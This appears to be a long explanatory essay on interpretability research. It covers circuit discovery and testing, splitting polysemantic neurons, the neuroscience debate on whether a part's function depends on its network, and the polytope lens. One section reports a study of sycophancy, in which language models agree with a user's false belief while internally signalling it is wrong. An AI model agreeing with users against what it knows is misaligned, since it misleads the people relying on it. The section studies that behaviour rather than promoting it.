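The estimate fails where L has levelled off. Suppose L rises steadily from −2 to −1 as a goes from 0 to 1, then stays at −1. If a is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, patching would lower L from −1 to −2, but the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so the score is zero. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With five points at a = 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so its average is 0.4.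 The score is then −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true effect of −1. Relevance patching (RelP), a newer method, also multiplies an activation difference by a gradient, but it computes the gradient by different rules, for instance by treating the attention patterns as fixed.

Finally, the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring parts. Li and Subramani take the top 10 per cent for each example, then define the task's circuit as the parts that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. They also try many other thresholds.

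### Testing a circuit

To measure sufficiency, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, replace all activations outside the circuit with those from another input and compute

faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the other input's answer. D_full is the value for the intact model, D_circuit the value when only the circuit is intact, and D_none the value when every part is replaced. If these are 5, 4 and −1, faithfulness is 5/6, or 83 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues use the smallest circuit that exceeds 80 per cent.

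Li and Subramani measure necessity by setting the circuit's activations to zero. Removing any large set of parts harms a model, so they also remove a control set, which contains the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks chosen at random from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without control set − accuracy without circuit) / accuracy of intact model

If a model scores 90 per cent when intact, 72 per cent without the control set and 18 per cent without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.6.

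A circuit can pass both tests and still reveal little about its task. An MLP block that every later layer relies on would be necessary for addition, but also for every other task. Li and Subramani therefore add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts appear across examples, and specific, meaning that it matters more to its own task than other tasks' circuits do.

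### Separating a neuron's functions by their causes

Circuits can also help explain a single polysemantic neuron. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) assume that each of a neuron's functions has its own path through the earlier layers. One of their examples is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to hairy dogs and to mazes. Suppose, for simplicity, that it adds the outputs of two earlier neurons, one for fur and one for corridors. A dog gives these neurons activations of 2 and 0, and a maze gives them 0 and 2. The polysemantic neuron's activation is 2 in both cases, but it comes from the fur neuron for the dog and from the corridor neuron for the maze.

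In general, Dreyer and colleagues calculate the contribution of an earlier neuron i to neuron k as

R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i

where A stands for activation. They collect the 100 images on which neuron k fires most strongly and, for each image, list the contributions of all neurons in the preceding layer. A clustering algorithm, k-means, divides these lists into a chosen number of groups. The average of each group defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose average is closest to its own contributions.

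Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, a common type of image classifier. To judge the groups, they cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron, then measured the distances within and between groups using CLIP, a separate model that places similar images close together. Grouping by contributions separated the images better than grouping by the activations of the neuron's own layer, and almost as well as grouping by the output of DINOv2, a vision model given the cropped images themselves. The results were similar with two to five groups and in all three networks.

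Contributions probably work better because they include only what the neuron uses, while a layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the activations of its layer also varied with unrelated objects, such as aeroplanes and boats.

Some neurons split into clearly different functions, such as lipstick and boars. Another split into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which one could equally call a single function. The split alone does not settle such cases, because k-means set to two groups divides even a coherent neuron in two. One has to judge from the distance between the groups whether the division is worthwhile.

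PURE explains why the neuron fires on a given image, but only in terms of the preceding layer's state. It does not explain how later layers distinguish the dog from the maze when they receive the same activation of 2 for both. The contributing neurons may also be polysemantic, in which case naming them doesn't fully explain the path.

### What has followed PURE

One later method helps researchers decide which neurons to split. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) scores a neuron by how well its 50 most activating image patches form clusters, whether the clusters match labelled classes, and whether each cluster has a clear name. In a ResNet-50, neurons in the last group of layers scored higher than those in the previous group. Pasting in a patch that matched one of a neuron's clusters raised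 the neuron's activation more than pasting in a control patch did, which is causal evidence that the neuron responds to that cluster.

The check for chance clusters is less convincing because it compares the patches with randomly rotated copies of the same data. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the copies should cluster just as well as the originals, whether or not the clusters are real. The comparisons with class labels and names do not have this problem.

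*DUNE* uses a clustering method that determines the number of groups automatically, then divides the neuron's incoming weights among subunits. If an earlier unit contributes clearly more to one group, its whole weight goes to that group's subunit. Otherwise, all the subunits get an equal share. In the simplified example, one subunit would read from the fur neuron and the other from the corridor neuron. Researchers can alter a subunit, whereas a virtual neuron only labels a group of images.

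In DINOv2, the average score for predicting a unit's activation from a single concept was 34.1 for these subunits, 33.0 for the best sparse autoencoder, and 10.5 for the original neurons. The subunits also reproduce the original neuron exactly, but so would any division of the weights that adds up to the original, so the exact match is no evidence that the network uses the subunits as separate parts. *DUNE* also splits each neuron independently, so subunits of different neurons may duplicate each other, and the description of the layer can be redundant even if every neuron is split well.

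In language models, it is also hard to decide what counts as a separate function. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports three explanations for one neuron in a Llama model: code that accesses fields or attributes, keywords such as "Select", and function names with their parameters. All three concern code, so they may be aspects of one function.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani tested whether whole circuits are consistent and specific. Their tasks were completing sentences with a name, adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, answering multiple-choice questions about colours in a passage, and answering easy and hard school science questions. They used two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and one of Qwen3 4B. For each task, they extracted circuits from 1,000 examples and measured the effects of ablation on 200 others. They did this once with heads and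 whole MLP blocks, which they call components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

They measure consistency by reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They measure specificity by how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is, on average. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 35 points on average, the specificity gap is 25 points.

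| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse is true of neuron circuits. Reuse of 3.9 per cent means that the task's circuit leaves out about 96 per cent of the neurons in a typical example's circuit, but it is still well above chance. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of the examples, and reuse would be zero.

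Some tasks did not follow the averages. Ablating the neuron circuit for the name task left accuracy on that task unchanged. Ablating the circuits for true-or-false expressions had little effect at either level, perhaps partly because some models were barely better than guessing on this task and had little accuracy to lose. The main results held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, with a specificity gap of 1.6 points for EAP-IG's component circuits and 36.1 points for its neuron circuits.

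Li and Subramani compared the circuits of each pair of tasks to see whether task-specific components were hard to detect within a large shared set. They kept only components that appeared in every example's circuit, and separately ablated those shared by both tasks and those found in only one task's circuit. For every task except addition, ablating the shared components did the most damage. The components found only in the addition circuit accounted for 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent of the accuracy on other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating components found only in a task's own circuit generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task.

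### Why component circuits look alike

The circuits lack specificity partly because their components are so large. In Llama 3.2 3B, EAP-IG includes all 28 MLP blocks in the addition circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical circuit contains most of the 26 MLP blocks and few or no attention heads. A model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at every task, so ablating such a circuit reveals little about which task the circuit serves. Too few blocks also remain outside the circuit for a matched control, which makes the circuit's necessity score hard to interpret.

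A high overlap is then almost unavoidable. Li and Subramani measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number of parts in at least one of them. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 18, so their overlap is at least 0.69. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG found identical circuits for completing names and for evaluating logical expressions.

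When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models, but at 5 per cent and above, the specificity gaps were again mostly close to zero. In the Gemma models, where RelP selects fewer MLP blocks, its component circuits had specificity gaps of about 13 points. The value of 0.7 points therefore describes one method at one circuit size. The low specificity of component circuits holds more widely, but with exceptions.

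The two discovery methods also differ in which components they identify as important. On average, their circuits for the same task have an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks have an overlap of 0.56. For circuits of 50 components each, these values correspond to about 19 and 36 shared components. RelP's circuits for different tasks have a lower overlap, about 0.38, but this is still higher than the 0.23 between methods on the same task. At the level of neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task have an overlap of 0.16.

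Changing the method thus changes a component circuit more than changing the task does, which weakens any inference from the list of parts alone. If two tasks appear to use the same units, that may be because the method tends to select those units. EAP-IG, for example, finds more parts in early layers than RelP does. An overlap that both methods find would be stronger evidence that the model uses the same units for both tasks.

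### Coarse and fine units

Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can share a block and use largely different neurons within it. The neuron circuits suggest that this is common, since their overlap is at most 0.19 for any two tasks except the easy and hard science questions, which come from the same benchmark. Calling an MLP block a reused unit is correct in such cases but explains little, because each task may use a different part of the block.

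In model editing, engineers change selected weights to alter a fact that the model has learned. Li and Subramani warn that if many tasks depend on the same weights, an edit may affect more than the intended fact. Their results apply less directly to interventions that change a single direction in activation space and leave the rest of the unit unchanged.

Finer units are easier to match to a task, but no short list of neurons describes how the model performs the whole task. Li and Subramani tested whether autoencoder latents offer a compromise, using existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents per layer. Mean reuse was 17.3 per cent for latents, 9.4 per cent for neurons and over 90 per cent for components. Most of the latents' advantage over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for latents and 4 per cent for neurons. The specificity gap, here given as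 a percentage of the intact model's accuracy, was 28.3 for latents and 29.7 for neurons.

The feature circuits were much smaller, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons, so they give a shorter description with about the same strengths and weaknesses. Li and Subramani tried larger autoencoders on three tasks, but these did not improve consistency. The result is preliminary because it covers only one model.

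The name task suggests one reason why the fine units vary. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 latents that recurred in at least half of the examples, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. But when they instead ablated each example's own most important latents, the log-probability of the correct name fell by at least 12, so its probability fell by a factor of more than 160,000. They conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. The model could still perform the same operation on different names each time. A fixed list of latents would miss that operation because it omits the latents the answer depends on.

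### Different circuits for one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a simple copying task to test whether finding different circuits for the same task on different examples means that the model has several ways of performing it. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

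The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that the method selected for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between bands. Even within one band, repeated extractions produced different circuits that performed the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these misleading differences between circuits "phantom specialization".

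To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they first confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different groups of components. They then ran the tests they had used on the Pythia models and found differences in both the circuits and their functions. The tests on the Pythia models could still have missed very small advantages, or specialisation within a component.

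The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. If a method selects one of the ten connections that leave a head, many studies still keep all ten when they test the circuit. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing only the selected connections, trying each circuit on the other conditions, and retaining the connections that most runs find. Other work uses proofs and experiments to address the more general question of whether a network has a unique explanation.

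Nikankin and colleagues found that parts of different circuits can be interchangeable even when one circuit handles images and the other handles text. They compared circuits in three vision-language models for pairs of tasks, such as counting objects in a picture and counting words in a list. On average, the circuits for the two versions of a task shared about 18 per cent of their components. The overlap was just 12 per cent in the part of the circuit that processed the question, even though the question used the same words in both versions.

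They then swapped parts of the circuits between the two versions. Swapping the parts that processed the question or produced the answer had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the parts that processed the picture or the list reduced it sharply. The swaps showed where the circuits differed in function. The overlap scores alone could not have shown this, because overlap was also low where the functions matched.

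### Heads shared by two behaviours

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, describes a case in which sharing seems to go beyond a similar list of parts. The paper compares sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, with a task about whether factual statements are true. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output changed between users with correct and incorrect opinions, and how much it changed between true and false statements about other subjects. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the 15 heads that changed most on one task were also among the top 15 on the other, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40 to 87 per cent, with a median of 67 per cent.

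Pandey used control tasks to estimate how much of this overlap was ordinary reuse. Unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic shared 4 to 7 times as many heads as chance would predict, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that required a judgement of correctness. When Pandey removed that judgement from a factual task, the overlap in Gemma 2 2B fell from 13 heads to 5. The effects of patching on the two tasks also had a correlation of 0.993 across 275 connections in that model, which is much better evidence for a shared mechanism than overlap alone.

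But the two behaviours depend on these heads to different degrees. Setting the shared heads to zero raised sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, and that the model needs this signal to resist the user but not to judge the statement. If so, the heads take part in both computations, although only one fails without them. In the largest models, replacing the heads' activations with averages no longer showed that the heads were necessary, which Pandey attributes to redundancy. Many of the same heads also contribute to agreement with opinions, but they affect the residual stream differently when they do.

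### Is overlap a failure of the method?

Li and Subramani consider a reply to their own criticism, which is that circuits may overlap because training produces general-purpose operations that a good discovery method ought to find in every task. Induction heads show that such operations exist. Li and Subramani also cite a study of GPT-2 Medium by Merullo and others, in which the circuit for completing names shared 78 per cent of its attention heads with a circuit for a task about coloured objects.

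To examine the reply, Li and Subramani looked at the 17 components that EAP-IG found in all six circuits of Llama 3.2 3B. Three were attention heads. One head directed 76 per cent of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, a common pattern known as an attention sink. Another directed 74 per cent to the body of the prompt. It directed 34 per cent to the digits and, in the name task, 47 per cent to the names. This head plausibly does one job, finding the tokens that matter for the question. However, the analysis covers only 16 prompts per task and does not show what the head writes to the residual stream.

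The other 14 shared components were MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani did not analyse individually. They suggest that these blocks store knowledge or transform tokens into a form that later layers can use. But if a block performed the same operation for every task, the neuron circuits would probably share more neurons than they do. This inference is somewhat uncertain because the neurons used vary between examples, and a task's neuron circuit misses most of those that any single example uses. The reply is therefore reasonable for some attention heads but so far has little support for MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared set.

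The disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP is another reason to test the reply further before accepting it. A general-purpose operation should be detectable by more than one method, and a description of it should predict what happens when researchers patch the unit in a task they have not yet examined. Even an operation that passed these tests would explain only what the tasks have in common. If the same head attends to digits in a sum and to names in a sentence, something in the rest of the network must determine which tokens it attends to.

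## The argument from neuroscience that a part's function depends on its network

Many brain regions take part in unrelated tasks, as do the attention heads and MLP blocks that appear in several circuits. Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether one can state what such a brain region does without describing the network around it.

### Explaining a system by its parts

The standard account comes from the philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel. They hold that one explains what a system does by finding the relevant parts and showing how their organisation produces the behaviour. To explain why a car accelerates, one describes the engine, the accelerator and the fuel tank, and leaves out the mudflaps. In *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, Anderson (2015) calls this account componential mechanism and divides it into four steps:

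- identify the phenomenon;
- identify the system that exhibits it;
- identify the smaller parts that matter, and their properties;
- describe how the organisation of these parts makes the system behave as it does.

Craver's main example is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse of a neuron. At rest, the voltage across the cell's membrane is about −70 millivolts. When sodium channels open, positively charged sodium ions flow in and drive the voltage towards +55 millivolts. These channels then close, while positively charged potassium ions flow out through other channels and bring the voltage back down. The potassium channels close late, so the voltage falls below its resting value for about a millisecond. The explanation refers to ions, channels and pumps, all much smaller than the neuron. On the standard account, an explanation always goes from smaller parts to the larger system.

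Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers seek explanations of this general kind when they look for circuits. A counterexample in the brain might therefore also affect what researchers should expect from circuits.

### A dendrite that prefers one direction

Anderson's counterexample is the starburst amacrine cell, a neuron in the retina whose branches, called dendrites, spread out from the cell body in all directions. Each dendrite works largely independently and releases neurotransmitter, the chemical that affects other cells, when a light moves along it from the cell body to the tip. A dendrite that extends to the right therefore responds most strongly to rightward motion.

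The dendrite responds more strongly to outward motion partly because of the order in which its inputs arrive. Bipolar cells, which respond to light with little or no preference for direction, excite the dendrite along its whole length, and neighbouring bipolar cells connect to neighbouring points. Light moving outward excites these points in sequence towards the tip, where the dendrite releases its transmitter. Light moving inward also builds up excitation, but the response at the tip is weaker. Calcium channels in the dendrite amplify the response to outward motion.

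Neighbouring starburst cells also contribute. Suppose two lie side by side, and a dendrite pointing right from the left cell overlaps with one pointing left from the right cell. A light moving right first travels outward along the left cell's dendrite, which releases the inhibitory transmitter GABA onto the right cell's. GABA acts slowly and lasts a long time, whereas excitation rises and fades quickly, so whichever arrives first tends to dominate. By the time the light reaches the right cell's dendrite, that dendrite is already inhibited and hardly responds. If the light moves left, the right cell's dendrite responds first and inhibits the left cell's. The same overlapping wiring thus helps make one dendrite respond more strongly to rightward motion and the other to leftward motion.

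Here the mechanism that explains the dendrite's behaviour extends beyond the dendrite and is much larger than it. It includes calcium channels and synapses, which are smaller than the dendrite, but also the neighbouring dendrites.

The direction-selective ganglion cells, which receive signals from starburst cells, are a more extreme case because nothing inside them seems to make them prefer a direction. Starburst dendrites that prefer the opposite direction connect to each ganglion cell and suppress its response to motion in that direction. When experimenters eliminated the starburst cells from the retina, the ganglion cells lost their selectivity.

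I find it natural to treat the ganglion cell as the better example.

A starburst dendrite still prefers outward motion when drugs block the inhibition between cells, so its neighbours only strengthen that preference.

### Enabling constraints

Anderson proposes the term "enabling constraint" for the relation between such a mechanism and the part it affects. He defines it as a physical relation between a system and other entities or mechanisms, at the same or a different level of description, through which they change the relative probabilities of the system's possible functional outcomes.

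An enabling constraint gives a part a function by limiting it, whereas an ordinary constraint, such as handcuffs, only reduces what something can do. Suppose that a ganglion cell without starburst cells fires in response to 90 per cent of leftward movements and 90 per cent of rightward ones. Its firing carries no information about direction. If inhibition makes it respond to only 10 per cent of leftward movements, the cell fires less often, but nine out of ten of its responses are now to rightward movements, provided both directions are equally common.

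Enabling constraints can also be mutual, as between the two overlapping dendrites, whereas a whole cannot be part of one of its own parts. This difference is one reason Anderson thinks the standard account needs an addition.

An enabling constraint of this kind is an example of network state, since the activity of other cells changes what a part responds to. But the definition is so broad that it covers almost any input to a neuron, because almost any input changes the probability that the neuron fires. The term therefore explains little until one specifies which outcomes become more likely and by how much.

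### Where to draw the boundary

A defender of the standard account can reply that the system is larger than the dendrite. If the system includes the bipolar cells and the neighbouring dendrites, it contains the whole mechanism.

Anderson anticipates this reply and rejects it. Neuroscientists attribute direction selectivity to dendrites, and he sees no good reason to overrule them. Besides, the larger mechanism produces a rightward preference in one dendrite and a leftward preference in another, so it does not itself prefer rightward motion. One could try to define a separate mechanism for each direction, but both would need the same bipolar cells and the same two dendrites.

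The dendrite detects direction by itself when drugs block the inhibition. Inhibition helps it do this, so Anderson argues that restoring the inhibition can hardly reduce the dendrite's role to signalling the result. This is a reply to the possible claim that the whole mechanism, not the dendrite, detects the direction.

Kohler, in *Carving the Brain at its Joints*, a commentary on Anderson's paper, argues for attributing the phenomenon to the larger system. Scientists sometimes revise their view of what exhibits a phenomenon after they discover how it works, which Bechtel and Richardson call reconstituting the phenomenon. Kohler thinks they should do so here, and cites a study of the mouse retina in which Kim and others found that one type of bipolar cell mainly contacts the starburst dendrite near the cell body, while another type contacts it further out. The first type responds at least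 50 milliseconds later than the second.

For example, suppose a light takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the two sets of contacts, and the delay is also 50 milliseconds. If the light moves outward, the delayed signal from the inner contacts arrives at the same time as the signal from the outer ones, and the two add up. If it moves inward, the signals arrive 100 milliseconds apart. No single element of this circuit accounts for the selectivity, so Kohler attributes it to the circuit as a whole. He takes the same view of motion detection in flies and in the visual cortex.

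In *Functional Attributions and Functional Architecture*, Anderson concedes that his addition is "strictly speaking unnecessary", but he objects that Kohler's approach attributes functions to larger and vaguer systems and removes, by stipulation, the distinction between a mechanism that coincides with a system and one that only partly overlaps with it. He adds that Kim and others themselves assign a preferred direction to each dendrite and say it is incorrect to assign a single one to the whole cell. In his view, the choice depends on whether the brain consists of nearly separate components, which would suit Kohler's approach, or of many overlapping hierarchies.

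Anderson and Kohler agree about which cells and connections matter but disagree about what to call direction-selective. Their dispute gives them no reason to predict different results if an experimenter blocked one of these connections. The case therefore threatens decomposition less than it may seem to, and Anderson accepts that the mechanism consists of its parts. It does show that an explanation of one part may have to include other parts of the same size. But a starburst dendrite has only one function in this example, so the case does not by itself show how to explain a part that has several.

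### Brain regions that serve many tasks

The idea that each brain region contributes to several functions is central to the theory of neural reuse, which Anderson (2015) summarises in *Précis of After Phrenology*. According to this theory, cognitive functions depend on cooperation among many regions.

Weiskopf collects some of the evidence in *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*. In a review of 35 brain-imaging studies, on average, each task involved 3.3 regions and each region was involved in 3.4 tasks. A later analysis of more than 1,100 experimental tasks identified pairs of regions that were active together more often than chance would predict. Compared with randomly built networks, the networks for different kinds of task shared more regions but fewer of these pairs. The brain thus seems to use the same regions in different combinations.

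Weiskopf doubts that such networks are mechanisms in the classical sense. The parts of a machine have dedicated functions, and one can often replace a part without disturbing the others. But two cognitive functions may depend on the same regions, in which case Weiskopf says they have entangled realisers. An intervention on those regions may then affect both functions, and activity there is poor evidence of which one is in use.

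One response is to doubt that the two functions are distinct. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack suggests reconsidering the distinction between two psychological concepts if brain activity separates both from a third concept but not from each other. Lenartowicz and others applied this idea to imaging studies and had difficulty distinguishing task switching from either response selection or response inhibition.

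Weiskopf thinks task switching could still be real. His test is whether researchers can manipulate a variable systematically and produce large, specific effects, for example by giving people a second task that overloads one component of a psychological model. A model of brain networks may pass the same test with different variables. In that case, he argues, both models describe real causal structures, even if nobody can match their parts one to one.

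But the imaging evidence doesn't settle how much different tasks share individual neurons. A brain region that contributes to several tasks could contain a separate group of neurons for each, much as two tasks can share an MLP block but use largely different neurons within it.

### Functions that change with context

Burnston (2019), in *Getting over Atomism*, describes a brain region where this explanation fails. Neuroscientists have generally held that area MT, part of the visual cortex, represents motion, but 94 per cent of its cells are selective for both motion and depth. The two kinds of response are statistically independent, and both help to predict an animal's judgements. One cannot divide the area into motion cells and depth cells, since most cells would belong to both groups. A description broad enough to cover both functions, such as "processes visual information", would also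 fit many other areas.

Burnston uses MT to argue against atomism, the view that one can specify each part's function with little reference to the rest of the system and then explain the system from these functions. Critics whom he calls holists also reject atomism, but they argue further that if a part's function depends on context, interactions and network structure, then decomposition fails, and mechanistic explanation fails with it.

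Burnston replies that decomposition does not require fixed functions. His alternative, contextualism, requires that one can state what each part does within a given context, and that different parts vary in different ways as the context changes. For instance, MT and a neighbouring visual area may both represent several properties, but not the same properties in the same contexts.

The claim that a part's function depends on context could become too easy to satisfy. If researchers assign a new function for every new context, they end up with a list of past observations with no predictive value. Burnston therefore recommends looking for changes of context that leave a function intact. For example, the visual area MT represents depth in both stationary and moving scenes, so researchers can expect it to represent depth at untested speeds too.

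Burnston later adds, in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (2022), that there must be discoverable mechanisms by which the system recognises a context and reorganises its parts. The holist Michael Silberstein objects that mechanists who accept this much complexity differ from their opponents only in vocabulary. But the added condition gives the disagreement some substance, because a search for such mechanisms can fail.

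The evidence from MT is also consistent with MT's function staying the same. MT might carry the motion and depth signals at once, with context affecting which one the rest of the brain uses. Later brain areas could separate the two signals by reading each along its own direction in MT's activity, as the next layer can do with the two rotated neurons.

### What a part can do and what it does

In *Context and Neural Function*, Barack (2024) takes a position between contextualism and the view that functions never vary. He distinguishes the competence to perform a function from its performance. People who make a slip of the tongue still know their language, and MT keeps its competence to signal motion while a monkey looks at a motionless picture. To say which function MT performs at a given moment, one has to mention its input and perhaps other signals that control it, but its competence can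 remain the same across many contexts.

Burnston had already answered a similar proposal by arguing that an explanation of behaviour has to state what MT actually contributes, which changes with the context. Barack replies that neuroscientists also want generalisations that cover many occasions, including some on which the part fails. The two views seem to answer different questions. Predicting the effect of an intervention on one input requires knowing what the part is doing at that moment, while a general description of the part should include everything it can do.

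Barack treats competence as partly dependent on the network. MT always fails to signal touch, so it has no competence to do that. Some changes to a network can give its parts new competences or remove existing ones.

### Is any decomposition privileged?

Williams and colleagues apply ideas from this literature to artificial networks. They criticise the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase they quote from Sharkey and others, because it suggests that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only mechanistic level. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation and what needs explaining in another. Williams and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular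 purpose, not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

The neuroscience examples make a good case for explaining a system at several levels, but a weaker one for accepting rival decompositions at the same level. Explanations in terms of neurons and ion channels fit together because neurons contain ion channels. Two autoencoders trained with different seeds may divide the same layer into two sets of latents that do not fit together in this way.

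A decomposition can be wrong even if there is no single right one, as when autoencoders missed most of the known features in artificial data. Tests of prediction and intervention should expose some of these errors, but only if they include inputs beyond those on which the decomposition already works.

### What would carry over to artificial networks

The weights of a trained network normally stay fixed while it runs, so a neuron always applies the same function to the numbers it receives. Context can still change those numbers and the effect of the neuron's output. In the brain, by contrast, learning and chemical modulation can change how a cell responds to the same input. Arguments about changing functions therefore apply more narrowly to artificial networks.

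In a weak form, Anderson's argument applies to almost every hidden neuron, because each gets its selectivity from earlier neurons, much as the ganglion cells get theirs from starburst cells. Circuit diagrams already represent this dependence. A closer parallel would require units that sharpen each other's selectivity. Neurons in the same MLP block cannot do this directly, since none of them receives input from the others. The pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads in InceptionV1 are more promising, because they inhibit each other over three layers. Researchers could remove the inhibitory weights and measure how much worse the neurons distinguish the two orientations. If they did much worse, an explanation of the left-facing neurons would have to include the right-facing pathway, though not necessarily the rest of the network.

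Weiskopf's argument would carry over only if the functions remained inseparable however one chose the parts. In the rotated layer, two features share neurons, but one can remove either feature along its direction without affecting the other, so shared neurons are not enough. The argument would apply if two variables in a well-tested account of the model's algorithm responded separately to changes in the input, but no practical intervention on neurons, latents or directions could change one without changing the other.

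Burnston's contextualism would require a unit that makes different contributions in different contexts and an identifiable part of the network that causes the difference. An attention head that finds the relevant tokens in every task would not qualify, because its contribution stays the same. Experiments on language models can test whether a unit's contribution changes in ways that no single description covers. If it does, and researchers can find no mechanism that produces the change, the result would favour the holists.

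Barack's distinction requires a standard for what a unit is competent to do, as opposed to what it happens to do. He lists evolution, development, learning and control as possible sources of this standard in the brain, and training is the obvious counterpart in an artificial network. If a neuron's responses to cats and to cars both helped to reduce the loss during training, we could reasonably say that the neuron has two functions. A response that arose only from interference would be a side effect. As with interference weights, we cannot always use the size of a response to tell whether it is a function or a side effect.

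Researchers have much better access to an artificial network than to a brain. Kohler points out that brain lesions rarely affect only one site, and that magnetic stimulation of one region can change activity in remote ones. In an artificial network, researchers can read every weight and activation, change any one of them, and repeat an input exactly. The effects of a change also spread, but researchers can track them through every later layer or hold other activations fixed. Imprecise tools may therefore explain some of the difficulty of isolating functions in the brain, but they can't explain a similar difficulty in artificial networks.

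Full access to a network lets researchers test directly whether a unit's function depends on the rest of the network, though it does not determine which parts an explanation should use. They can hold the unit's activation constant, change the activations around it, and check whether its effect on the output changes. If the effect stays the same across a wide range of these changes, they can describe what the unit's output does within that range without mentioning the state of the rest of the network.

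## How task and input change what a shared unit does

Three neurons are enough to make a unit's effect depend on the rest of its network. Let u be the output of an upstream neuron, between 0 and 1, and let g be a second signal that is either 0 or 1. Two later ReLU neurons read both signals, and the network outputs the difference between them:

y = ReLU(u + g − 1) − ReLU(u − g)

When g is 1, the first ReLU neuron passes on u and the second stays off, so y = u. When g is 0, the first stays off and the second passes on u, so y = −u. Raising u by 0.5 therefore raises y by 0.5 when g is 1 and lowers it by 0.5 when g is 0, although no weight has changed. An experimenter who averaged over both cases would conclude that u has no effect.

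Attention can have a similar effect. A head multiplies what it reads at each position by an attention weight that depends on the text. If a unit writes 2 at some position and a later head gives that position a weight of 0.9, the result is 1.8. On another text, the same head might give the position a weight of 0.05, and the result would be only 0.1.

### Regions of activation space as units of meaning

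In the example, y = u + g − 1 wherever only the first ReLU neuron is on, and y = g − u wherever only the second is on. In any ReLU network, the inputs that turn on the same neurons form a region where the whole network reduces to one linear formula plus a constant. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed describing networks in terms of these regions instead of neurons or directions alone. They call each region a polytope, meaning a shape with flat sides, and label it with a code showing which neurons are on, so the two regions in the example are 10 and 01. Neighbouring polytopes differ by one neuron and usually apply similar formulas, so Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes.

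Black and colleagues argued that the meaning of a direction can depend on the size of the activations. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number leaves their direction unchanged but can switch later neurons on or off. When they did this to the activations for an image of a cougar, the network classified the image as a cheetah.

Their experiments gave the proposal limited support. Most groups of similar activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 had a single meaning, and grouping the on/off codes also worked. But the directions they extracted with a standard method were largely monosemantic too, so this result does not favour regions over directions. Boundaries between polytopes were denser between images of different classes than between those of the same class. The difference was small, but appeared only after training and grew in later layers. When Black and colleagues scaled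 activations up, the classification often changed even though there were few boundaries there. They had expected it to change where scaled activations crossed many boundaries, but the boundaries were densest when they scaled the activations down.

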